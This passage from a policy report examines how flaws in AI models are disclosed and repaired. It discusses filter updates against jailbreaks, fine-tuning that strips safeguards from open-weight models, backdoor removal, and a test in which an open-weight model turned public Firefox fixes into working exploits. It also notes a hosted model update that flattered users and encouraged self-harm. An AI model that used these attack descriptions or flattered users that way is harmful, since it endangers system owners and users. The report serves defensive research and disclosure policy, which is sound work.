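How quickly a repair spreads depends mainly on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so one change reaches every user at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company could not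 have withdrawn in the same way.

A product that runs on people's own devices, such as a browser or a phone's face recognition, changes on each device only when its user installs an update. If a product had 200 million users and half of those still on the old version updated each week, 12.5 million would still have the old version after four weeks.

Downloaded weights are harder still to replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses that build on them inherit their flaws and need not adopt an update. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a flawed model, which stops many casual users from getting it, but anyone who kept a copy can keep using and sharing it.

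| Setting | Who has to act | When the flawed version goes out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | When the developer replaces it |
| Product on users' devices | The developer, then each user | Gradually, as users update |
| Downloaded weights | The developer, then everyone who runs or has adapted the model | Possibly never |

Somebody who trained a similar system separately is worse off than any of these users, because the developer's repair will not fit it.

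### Why models are harder to repair than software

According to *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), flaws in machine learning tend to differ from software flaws in that repairs are often partial and expensive. The report cites a contest to make image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. The winning defence reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and required additional training on more than a billion images, yet altered images still fooled the classifier more than half the time.

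That trade-off is not worthwhile for most owners. Suppose the undefended classifier mislabels every altered picture and the defended one gets half of them right, which slightly overstates its accuracy. The defence then reduces total mistakes only if attackers supply more than a quarter of the pictures. An owner might still accept the extra mistakes if the ones attackers cause are much more dangerous.

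Retraining a large language model can cost too much even when the developer knows what went wrong. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify correcting the dataset and retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. The bug was a mistake in the dataset and not an attack, but fixing a security flaw could cost a developer a similar amount.

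A second difference is that many machine learning systems remain vulnerable for as long as people use them. Defences are costly, and a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, training a classifier to spot tanks that an attacker has disguised may make it easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there. Lohn and Hoffman compare such systems to software that its vendor no longer supports, like the copies of Windows XP that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017.

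The British government's policy is not to disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or vulnerable by design, because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. If governments applied that policy to machine learning, the owners of many systems would never hear about the flaws in them. Lohn and Hoffman want warnings to go to users as well as vendors, since users can add a second sensor or switch off a feature they cannot repair.

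They also expect flaws to vary from user to user. A phone that learns its owner's face may become vulnerable to a picture that has no effect on anyone else's phone. A security team therefore cannot tell who needs a repair just by checking a version number. Later results suggest that the variation has limits, at least for language models. The jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues developed on public base models often worked on versions others had fine-tuned, so a warning about a base model can be relevant to many products, though not necessarily all.

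### Whether the attacks are practical

The remaining difference is the most reassuring, but the evidence for it has changed the most. Lohn and Hoffman thought that attacks on machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory and more useful for warning of weaknesses than for exploiting them. For instance, a pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool a classifier from every angle and in every light, and one frame in which it fails could reveal the launcher. So they recommended including working attacks in disclosures. Owners could use them to test their systems, and criminals would gain little.

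This view describes the language models of 2025 and 2026 poorly, though it was reasonable in 2022, when most of the evidence came from image classifiers. An attacker can type a jailbreak directly into a chatbot, so a camera or poor lighting can't disrupt it, and the attacker can try again if it fails. In the 2025 agent competition described earlier, most models broke their rules in nearly every job when the organisers tried ten attacks on each.

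Resistance also varies a great deal between models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they had a stake in the result.

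People also remove safeguards outside laboratories, from image generators as well as from the thousands of text models mentioned earlier. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

But those cases of misuse do not show that criminals often practise on a public model and then attack someone else's product. The evidence for that still comes mostly from competitions and demonstrations. None of the evidence concerns cameras looking at missile launchers, so Lohn and Hoffman may still be right about attacks on physical objects. Their advice to publish working attacks is much riskier for a chatbot, because a reader may be able to copy the attack and use it the same day.

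### Repairing a hosted model with filters

The host of a language model can respond to a new jailbreak by changing a separate filter that checks what users send, instead of retraining the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works when the host has seen only one example of each kind of attack.

The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak and three language models, each with a filter that blocked suspicious prompts. For each kind, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the known attacks, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained the filters on these imitations and on harmless prompts, then tested them on new attacks of the same kinds and on unseen variants, such as a request in a different code.

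The retrained filter reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack, and by a factor of more than 15 for the variants. If a jailbreak and its variant had each worked 60% of the time, the jailbreak would then work less than 0.25% of the time and the variant less than 4%. Simpler filters based on text patterns also stopped most of the familiar attacks but did worse on the variants.

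The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly in the tests, so the improvement did not come from blocking far more of everything. Refusals of harmless prompts may rise more in practice, because the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

These are large effects for a repair that needs one example. However, the researchers chose the variants themselves and did not let attackers study the new filter and adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues later showed that letting attackers adapt can make a large difference.

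The method also depends on the host recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards. This is more likely if attackers experiment on the hosted model, since each attempt leaves a record. Someone who has practised on a public model may send the host only a single prompt, which the host has to notice. Public models therefore weaken this kind of repair by depriving the host of examples.

Despite these limits, Anthropic uses the framework in its safeguards and OpenAI has proposed similar methods for agents, according to *Rapid Poison* (2026). The paper also shows that attackers can interfere with the updating process.

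Stopping some attacks requires redesigning the filter rather than adding new examples. Anthropic's earlier filters checked a user's prompt and the model's answer separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the preceding conversation. A host can still make this change for all its customers at once, though it takes more work than adding examples.

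A filter update protects only the company that makes it. Another company with a similar model needs an example of the attack to update its own filter, so companies have a reason to warn each other.

### Repairing downloaded weights

Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily switch off a separate filter. This is a serious problem for preventing misuse. It matters less for the exposure of systems in use, because a bank that runs a customer service assistant on an open-weight model has no reason to disable its own filter. The bank can repair its product much as the host of a private model can, if it hears about the attack and has the staff to make the repair.

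Developers would prefer to build safeguards into the weights, so that every copy has them from the start. But those safeguards would have to survive further training by other people. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with defences meant to resist modification.

The researchers modified the models in nine ways, two of which used only harmless training data. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded modifications that made a model answer harmful requests but left it too impaired to answer them well. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, the evaluation by Souly and colleagues described earlier.

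At least one method raised the harmfulness score of every model above 0.74. The average over the malicious methods was 0.85 both for an ordinary Llama 3 8B model and for a version with CRL, one of the leading defences. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before anyone modified it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from not answering in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

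The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves and got similar results. None of the defences resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as those with 8 billion.

Most of this concerns misuse, because the person modifying the model wants to remove its safeguards. The harmless training is more relevant to exposure, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents wants to keep the safeguards, and even harmless data weakened them. After harmless training, the ordinary Llama 3 8B model had an average score of 0.35, which CRL reduced to 0.26.

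Defences also did better in a test with limited training, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it hardly helped against the full-strength version of the same attack. A defence that cannot stop a determined attacker might still help a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its training data.

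In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. She also considers open models essential to research and accountability.

A narrow repair to the weights can sometimes work. *Patcher* (2026) compares ways of removing backdoors, which are weaknesses planted in a model and activated by a particular trigger. In one set of tests, a language model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and four backdoors worked at least 94% of the time. Ten existing repair methods left nearly all of them almost as effective as before. The paper's new method reduced their success rates to 3% or less and lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points.

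The method's own designers produced these results, and a planted trigger is a much more specific problem than a general weakness to jailbreaks. Still, the results show that a model's weights can be changed without ruining the model. Everyone who had downloaded the original would still need to get the repaired file.

### How AI turned Firefox fixes into attacks

Publishing a repair can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, puts security fixes into its public code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognises a fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security specialists use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users.

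*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox and the public information available on the day that version was released, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. They wanted it to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

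The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, which KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists as 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies that provided access to the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

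The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A criminal group starting from nothing would also need to prepare, but could then reuse what it had built.

The published fixes were not enough by themselves. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw to get past another layer of protection. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would resist a better model or better instructions.

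Attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack even when the source code is hidden. Anthropic reports that its private model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code it did not have. Open-weight models may soon be able to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

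Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is public for a week before it ships, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an exploit has five days left to use that exploit, and longer against people who delay the update. Mozilla restricts access to its reports on repaired flaws until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). It ordinarily waits several months (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

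After the test, Mozilla said it would try not to publish fixes for different layers of protection at the same time, because attackers can combine the flaws they reveal. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla already withholds some of the tests that accompany a fix until the update ships. Both measures keep the fixes but give attackers fewer clues.

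The Firefox test concerns software and does not measure how quickly attackers can exploit flaws in models. A software fix changes particular lines of code, so an attacker can see where to look. Retraining a model can slightly change billions of weights, and the test does not show whether an AI could compare the old and new versions and work out what the developer had repaired.

Evidence suggests that AI will make it easier to exploit flaws from written clues. A paper about a new filter can also reveal what the old one missed, which would leave owners who still use the old one less time to react. AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software, which has the same patch gap as a browser. But if nobody is repairing a similar model, it matters little whether attackers need two days or two weeks, because its owner may still be exposed a year later.

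### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Publishing a flaw adds less danger if attackers were about to discover it themselves. Researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw, but their results vary widely.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 flaws for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Firefox, Chrome and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

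The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could recognise a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public. Their collection came from people who wanted to keep the flaws secret and may have preferred obscure ones. Herr and his colleagues used records of products that many people examine at once, often for rewards, so duplicate reports were more likely. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody.

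The difference matters when deciding whether to publish. In the earlier illustration, publishing became safer once attackers had more than a 35% chance of knowing about the flaw without publication. If the yearly rediscovery rate stayed constant and everyone who rediscovered the flaw were an attacker, that chance would take more than seven years to reach 35% at the RAND rate, but only two to three years at the higher rates.

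Both studies are from 2017, and AI has probably made rediscovery more common since. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. But some of the flaws that AI models found in Firefox had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, so a flaw that researchers could find can still go unfound for many years. Anyone with a similar model can now search the same code at modest cost.

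Different people who use the same model may also find the same flaws. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's test, says that GLM 5.3 discovered the unpublished Firefox flaw anew each time. Ament and colleagues say only that the attacks on the most recent versions used the flaw. If the news report is right, once one user of the model finds a flaw, others will probably find it soon.

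Mozilla believes this will eventually help defenders. When flaws are hard to find, an attacker can spend months looking for one, while the defender has to find them all. When they are easy to find, the defender can find and fix every one. In an article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway is less confident. She warns that AI is finding flaws at a speed and scale that repair has not yet matched, and calls for investment in automated repair. Mozilla has a large security team and can change its own code, but not everyone who runs old software has these advantages.

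These rates cannot simply be applied to models, because it is harder to tell when two people have found the same flaw. Jailbreaks with different wording might exploit the same weakness or different ones, whereas two reports about the same line of code clearly describe one bug. One could test this by training a filter on one jailbreak and checking whether it also blocks the other, as Peng and colleagues did with their variants, but the result would depend partly on how good the filter was.

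There is indirect evidence that people rediscover general methods of attack. In 2013, for example, two teams independently found a way to produce adversarial examples. The tests of MELON also suggest that skilled attackers could have done most of the damage without the published design, though less skilled attackers might have needed it.

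## Ways to get outside scrutiny with less exposure

A developer can invite scrutiny without publishing everything by letting outsiders query a system without seeing inside it, showing the weights to a few of them, or asking them to report flaws privately before telling the public. The owner of a similar system can also harden it against attacks developed on other systems. The value of each arrangement depends on which flaws outsiders can still find and how much the arrangement helps someone attack a similar system.

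### Graded access

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, describes several options between hosting a model and releasing its weights publicly. A developer can give selected researchers access, let approved users download the model, or widen access in stages.

| Access | Flaws outsiders can find | What attackers of similar systems gain |
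|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model | Those that show in the answers | Answers on which to train a substitute, though the host may notice |
| Inspection by selected researchers | Also causes inside the model and dormant abilities | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the weights or publishes too much |
| Download by approved users | The same, with more people looking | Little at first, but every extra copy makes a leak likelier |
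| Published weights | The same, with anyone looking | A permanent copy to practise on |

A developer that selects the researchers loses some of the variety that makes outsiders useful. In the earlier example, fifty independent examiners, each with a 5% chance of finding a flaw, had a 92% chance of finding it between them. Ten such examiners would have only a 40% chance. But if seeing the weights raised each examiner's chance to 20%, the ten would have an 89% chance. A small group with deep access can therefore do nearly as well as a much larger group without it, as long as its members don't all think alike, which is hard to guarantee when the developer picks them.

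Approved users can also leak the weights, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model. A developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy to trace a leak to its source. According to the framework, such marks can survive some changes to a model, but people can defeat them with some effort.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.ai published the weights last. The framework, which Z.ai helped write, presents this as a good example. The Anthropic tests described earlier showed that the stages did not give the model strong safeguards. But a staged release could still help other companies, because early partners could try their attacks on those companies' products and warn them before anyone can download the weights.

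### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that came in four sizes. In February it released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, but held back the larger ones and, according to Synced (2019), the code and training data. Georgetown's CSET records that the medium version followed in May, the large one in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

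OpenAI was worried about misuse, such as automated fake news. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, it said the delays between releases left time to analyse the risks and to apply lessons from the smaller models to the larger ones. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also describes research with selected partners.

Several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part without waiting for OpenAI to release the full model. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced on Twitter that he had replicated it and planned to publish the result. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University described their own copy of the largest version in *OpenGPT-2*, and released its weights while OpenAI's biggest public version still had 774 million parameters. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate.

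By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect and that training detectors on that text improved them, so people building detectors had a use for the version OpenAI was holding back.

The nine-month delay gave OpenAI time to study misuse, but the replications probably shortened how long the delay protected anyone. Releasing the smallest version first may limit exposure even less. The experiments described earlier suggest that a small model can be too weak to misuse and still share weaknesses with larger versions. A developer that releases a small model first should therefore check whether attacks on it also work on the large one.

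### Anthropic's bounty and public test

Outsiders can also test a system that stays private. In February 2025, Anthropic reported on two such tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it later redesigned to check prompts and answers together. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list.

The first test was a bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

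Anthropic opened the new version to the public from February 3 to 10, with eight questions, and 13,960 people tried it. Most of Anthropic's figures cover only the 339 who got past at least one question, and who spent a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a method that Anthropic judged universal and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

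It is tempting to conclude that the prototype was stronger. But suppose participants find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, at random. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44.

A filter no better than the second one would therefore have survived the bounty almost half the time. The tests also used different questions and attracted different people, so their results don't show which version is better.

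Human testers found out whether a single method could get answers to all eight questions, which automated testing had not settled. Anthropic had already tried 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Participants could find only flaws that showed in the answers, and couldn't examine the model's activations for a cause, as some did with gpt-oss-20b.

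Someone planning to attack a similar product could have used the week to practise with unusually good feedback, but only on Anthropic's servers, where every attempt left a record. Afterwards Anthropic described the successful strategies only in general terms and did not publish full prompts. A private system opened to public attack can therefore get a lot of scrutiny while revealing fairly little, provided its owner has the money and reputation to attract thousands of people.

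### Telling the people who can repair a flaw

Most outsiders who find flaws aren't taking part in a contest, and in software security they normally tell the vendor before the public, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Cattell and colleagues trace it back about 30 years and note that US regulators require it of medical device makers. Following it also gives researchers some evidence of good faith if a vendor threatens legal action.

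Their 2024 proposal adapts it to AI flaws. Developers would write longer model cards that state what a model is for, so people can judge whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated process would help people submit and reproduce reports.

The panel matters because either side can mislead with statistics. A researcher can make an ordinary error rate look damning by choosing the worst examples, and a vendor can dismiss a real problem by saying the system is performing within its normal limits, which outsiders cannot check. A flaw is also hard to reproduce when a vendor hosts the model, because users usually can't see which version they are using. Once the vendor repairs the flaw, nobody outside can show that it existed.

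Coordinated disclosure barely restricts the search for flaws, since anyone can still look for them. It mainly changes who learns of a flaw first, and attackers gain nothing from a report until somebody publishes or leaks it.

It works less well for owners of similar systems. Software security has a standard list of product names, which lets an organisation check quickly whether a newly announced vulnerability affects something it uses. Cattell and colleagues point out that machine learning has no such list. Even a complete list wouldn't show that a road-sign classifier shares a flaw with a competitor's, because the two products have different names and no code in common.

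### Warning every provider

A researcher who finds a flaw in several chatbots may have to report it several times. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight passed reports on to other organisations in some way. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

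They built a shared form to fix this, drawing on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for a broad definition of what people should be able to report. The form has six required fields. When a researcher names the affected model, the system suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should receive the report, and can send it to all of them at once. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the system keeps no central copy by default.

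*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that coordination centres let organisations subscribe to reports by label. Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to anything that affects cybersecurity. A company that had fine-tuned Llama could presumably subscribe too, without telling the public which model it uses. Labels could also name a popular dataset or training method, so that reports would reach some owners whose systems only resemble the one described.

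In April 2025 a real case tested how well such warnings work. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of security flaws, reported in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) that one jailbreak worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another on seven of them. Almost the same wording worked on each service. The centre rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought the shared weakness made them more serious.

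It notified five vendors on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published the notice on April 25. That gave the first five vendors 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17. Microsoft is missing from the list of notified vendors, although its Copilot was among the affected services.

The results are hard to judge. According to the notice, various vendors made statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement and lists the response of the other six as unknown. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also names it among the affected services. A smaller company with a similar chatbot could have learned from the notice that it should test its own product, but not how its larger competitors had solved the problem.

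Warning more providers also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report before publication, the chance of at least one leak is about 15% with eight recipients and about 64% with fifty. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their system does not keep one. A coordinator could send the working attack to the providers known to be affected and send everyone else a general warning with an offer to test their systems.

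### Protecting the people who report

Researchers who test private systems usually need an account, so a company can stop them by closing it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to voluntarily promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow accepted disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts. The paper also objects to companies deciding by themselves who has acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time.

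Promises not to punish researchers who test a system and report its flaws matter most for systems that stay private, because someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account to lose. These promises give attackers very little, since criminals already attack without permission. A criminal might pretend to be a researcher, but would have to report the flaw to keep up the pretence.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 companies that build AI products handle vulnerability reports. They list the paper, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability, and about 40% paid for valid reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

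Promises of legal protection appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But policies that mentioned AI were more detailed in nearly every respect, and many came from large model developers, so the difference does not mean that thinking about AI makes companies more willing to protect researchers.

Even companies that mention AI disagree about what they want to hear. These are some of the flaws whose status their policies made clear:

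| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies were more willing to hear about someone copying their model than about someone jailbreaking it. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. That is a sensible reason not to pay as much for every jailbreak as for a stolen password, but Google's explanation covers only its own users. A jailbreak that harms no other users of one service may also get past the safeguards of a bank's assistant, and the researcher who found it has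 been told that it is out of scope.

A company could accept such reports without paying for them, and a few companies already direct them to a separate channel. If the company then passed on the reports that seemed likely to apply to other systems, it would help the owners of those systems, whom its own fix cannot protect.

### Attacks collected in contests

Contest organisers collect thousands of working attacks, which are useful to both defenders and attackers. The organisers of the 2026 agent competition kept most of theirs private and shared the full collection only with government institutes.

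Providers may not need a full collection of jailbreaks to repair their filters. In the rapid-response experiments described earlier, one example of each kind of jailbreak was enough to block most others of that kind. An organiser could therefore give each affected provider a few examples privately and still pass on much of the benefit.

Keeping some attacks secret also preserves them for future tests. If organisers publish them all, developers can train on them, and a good score will then show only that a model has seen the attacks. But outsiders can't check a result without the attacks behind it. Sharing them with an independent institute partly solves this, although everyone else has to trust the institute.

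### Training against public models

Besides controlling what outsiders can see or when they hear about it, owners can assume that attackers have every public model and train their own system to resist attacks developed on those models. Sitawarin and colleagues designed their PubDef defence for such attacks.

The attacker can inspect every public model for the same task and use any known attack method, but cannot train a new model or send many queries to the target. The target's weights and training data stay secret. The limit on queries is realistic for products whose operators would soon notice repeated failures.

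The owner chooses a few public models and prepares altered pictures that fool them. Training then looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*; *θ*) + Σ *π*ᵢ ℓ(*x*ᵢ′, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *x*ᵢ′ is the picture altered by attack *i*, and *π*ᵢ is the weight that the owner gives that attack. The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary pictures, and the second rewards correct labels on altered ones. Ordinary adversarial training has to keep finding new attacks on the model as it changes. PubDef's attacks come from public models that don't change, so the owner can prepare them once, which roughly halves the cost of training.

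Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the problem as a game. The attacker had four public models, and the owner had four defended ones, each trained to resist attacks made with one of the public models. When both sides chose among their models at random, using the best probabilities for each side, the owner's model labelled 73% of altered pictures correctly. A single model trained against all four public models labelled between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on the attack. In this case, one good defence worked better than hiding which of several weaker ones was in use.

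The main tests used 24 public models and 11 attack methods, which gave 264 possible attacks. These are the results for photographs from ImageNet:

| Model | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The ImageNet version had trained on attacks from only three of the 24 public models. Its accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under the attacks used in training, so most of the protection carried over to attacks outside its training.

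PubDef's small loss of ordinary accuracy makes it much easier to justify than most defences. If *a* is the share of pictures that attackers have altered, PubDef makes fewer mistakes than the undefended model when

78.6(1 − *a*) + 63.0*a* > 80.4(1 − *a*),

which is true once *a* exceeds about 2.8%. The adversarially trained model needs about 32% before it is worth using. Both figures assume that every attacker uses the strongest attack.

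PubDef's protection depends on the model's weights staying secret. An attacker who has them can reduce accuracy to 0%, so PubDef is unsuitable for a model that runs on customers' phones. It is also weak against repeated queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, an attack with 1,000 queries cut accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the pictures raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%.

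A well-funded attacker could also train a private substitute, perhaps by using the target to label pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that this might get past PubDef, but did not measure how often. The early attack on Google's digit classifier is a reason for concern, because a new substitute defeated a version that had been retrained to resist attacks. Still, with PubDef in place, attackers can no longer rely on practicing on public models, which is free and invisible to the owner. They have to spend money or send queries again, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

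### Trying prompts on small models first

Transfer can also help the defender. If a jailbreak for a large model usually works on small ones too, the owner can run each prompt on a small model first and check the response. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a filter that works this way in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

Many filters check only the prompt, which takes little compute but misses requests whose purpose is well hidden. LlamaGuard 2, a common filter, caught only 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated method produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Filters that also check the answer can do better, but the large model must generate it first. Cai and colleagues instead use small "draft" models to generate several quick answers. An existing filter then checks the prompt along with these drafts to determine whether to pass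 the prompt to the large model.

The study measured how often jailbreaks carried over between models, using 30,000 jailbreak prompts, three large models and six small ones, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The rate varied, but the share of unsafe drafts was recognisably different for harmful and harmless prompts. The filter can therefore work even if some jailbreaks fail on some of the small models.

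On average, the method reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% compared with running LlamaGuard on the prompt alone, and by 17.4% compared with running it on both the prompt and the large model's answer. For the large Llama model, it took 97% less time than waiting for the full answer. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the other two filters.

The results behind those averages vary widely. The 17.4% has a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points, so the method almost certainly missed more jailbreaks than LlamaGuard in some tests. An owner would have to try it on their own model before relying on it.

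An attacker might also look for a prompt that works on the large model but produces harmless drafts from the small ones. If the owner's choice of small models is public, the attacker can test prompts privately. The owner could keep the choice secret and change it often, which makes it a better secret than a model's design. The agent competitions give some reason for optimism, because attacks that beat resistant models usually beat weaker ones too. The failures with image jailbreaks suggest that the method would be less useful for a product that accepts pictures.

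This defence uses public models much as PubDef does. Anyone can download the small models, so a company with no research staff could use them to protect its product, and each new release gives it more models to choose from.

### The cost of deliberate variety

An owner could instead try to make their model different from public models, so that attacks on those models don't carry over. One way is to train several models to make different mistakes and combine their answers. Sitawarin and colleagues compared PubDef with two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, each used with adversarial training.

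On CIFAR-10, the groups of models labelled about 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 60% to 67% under the strongest transfer attack. The best single adversarially trained model got 85.3% and 68.8%, so variety among the models had not improved resistance. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, TRS got 39.1% under attack, compared with 32.8% for a single adversarially trained model, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures. PubDef beat both group methods in each comparison. The researchers could not train either group method on ImageNet, because each requires several models and adversarial training takes a lot of computation for every model.

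Owners also have to choose which aspects of their systems to vary. When Sitawarin and colleagues selected public models to train against, how developers had trained a model mattered more than its architecture. A firm that picks an unusual architecture but trains it in the usual way may therefore be less different from its competitors than it expects.

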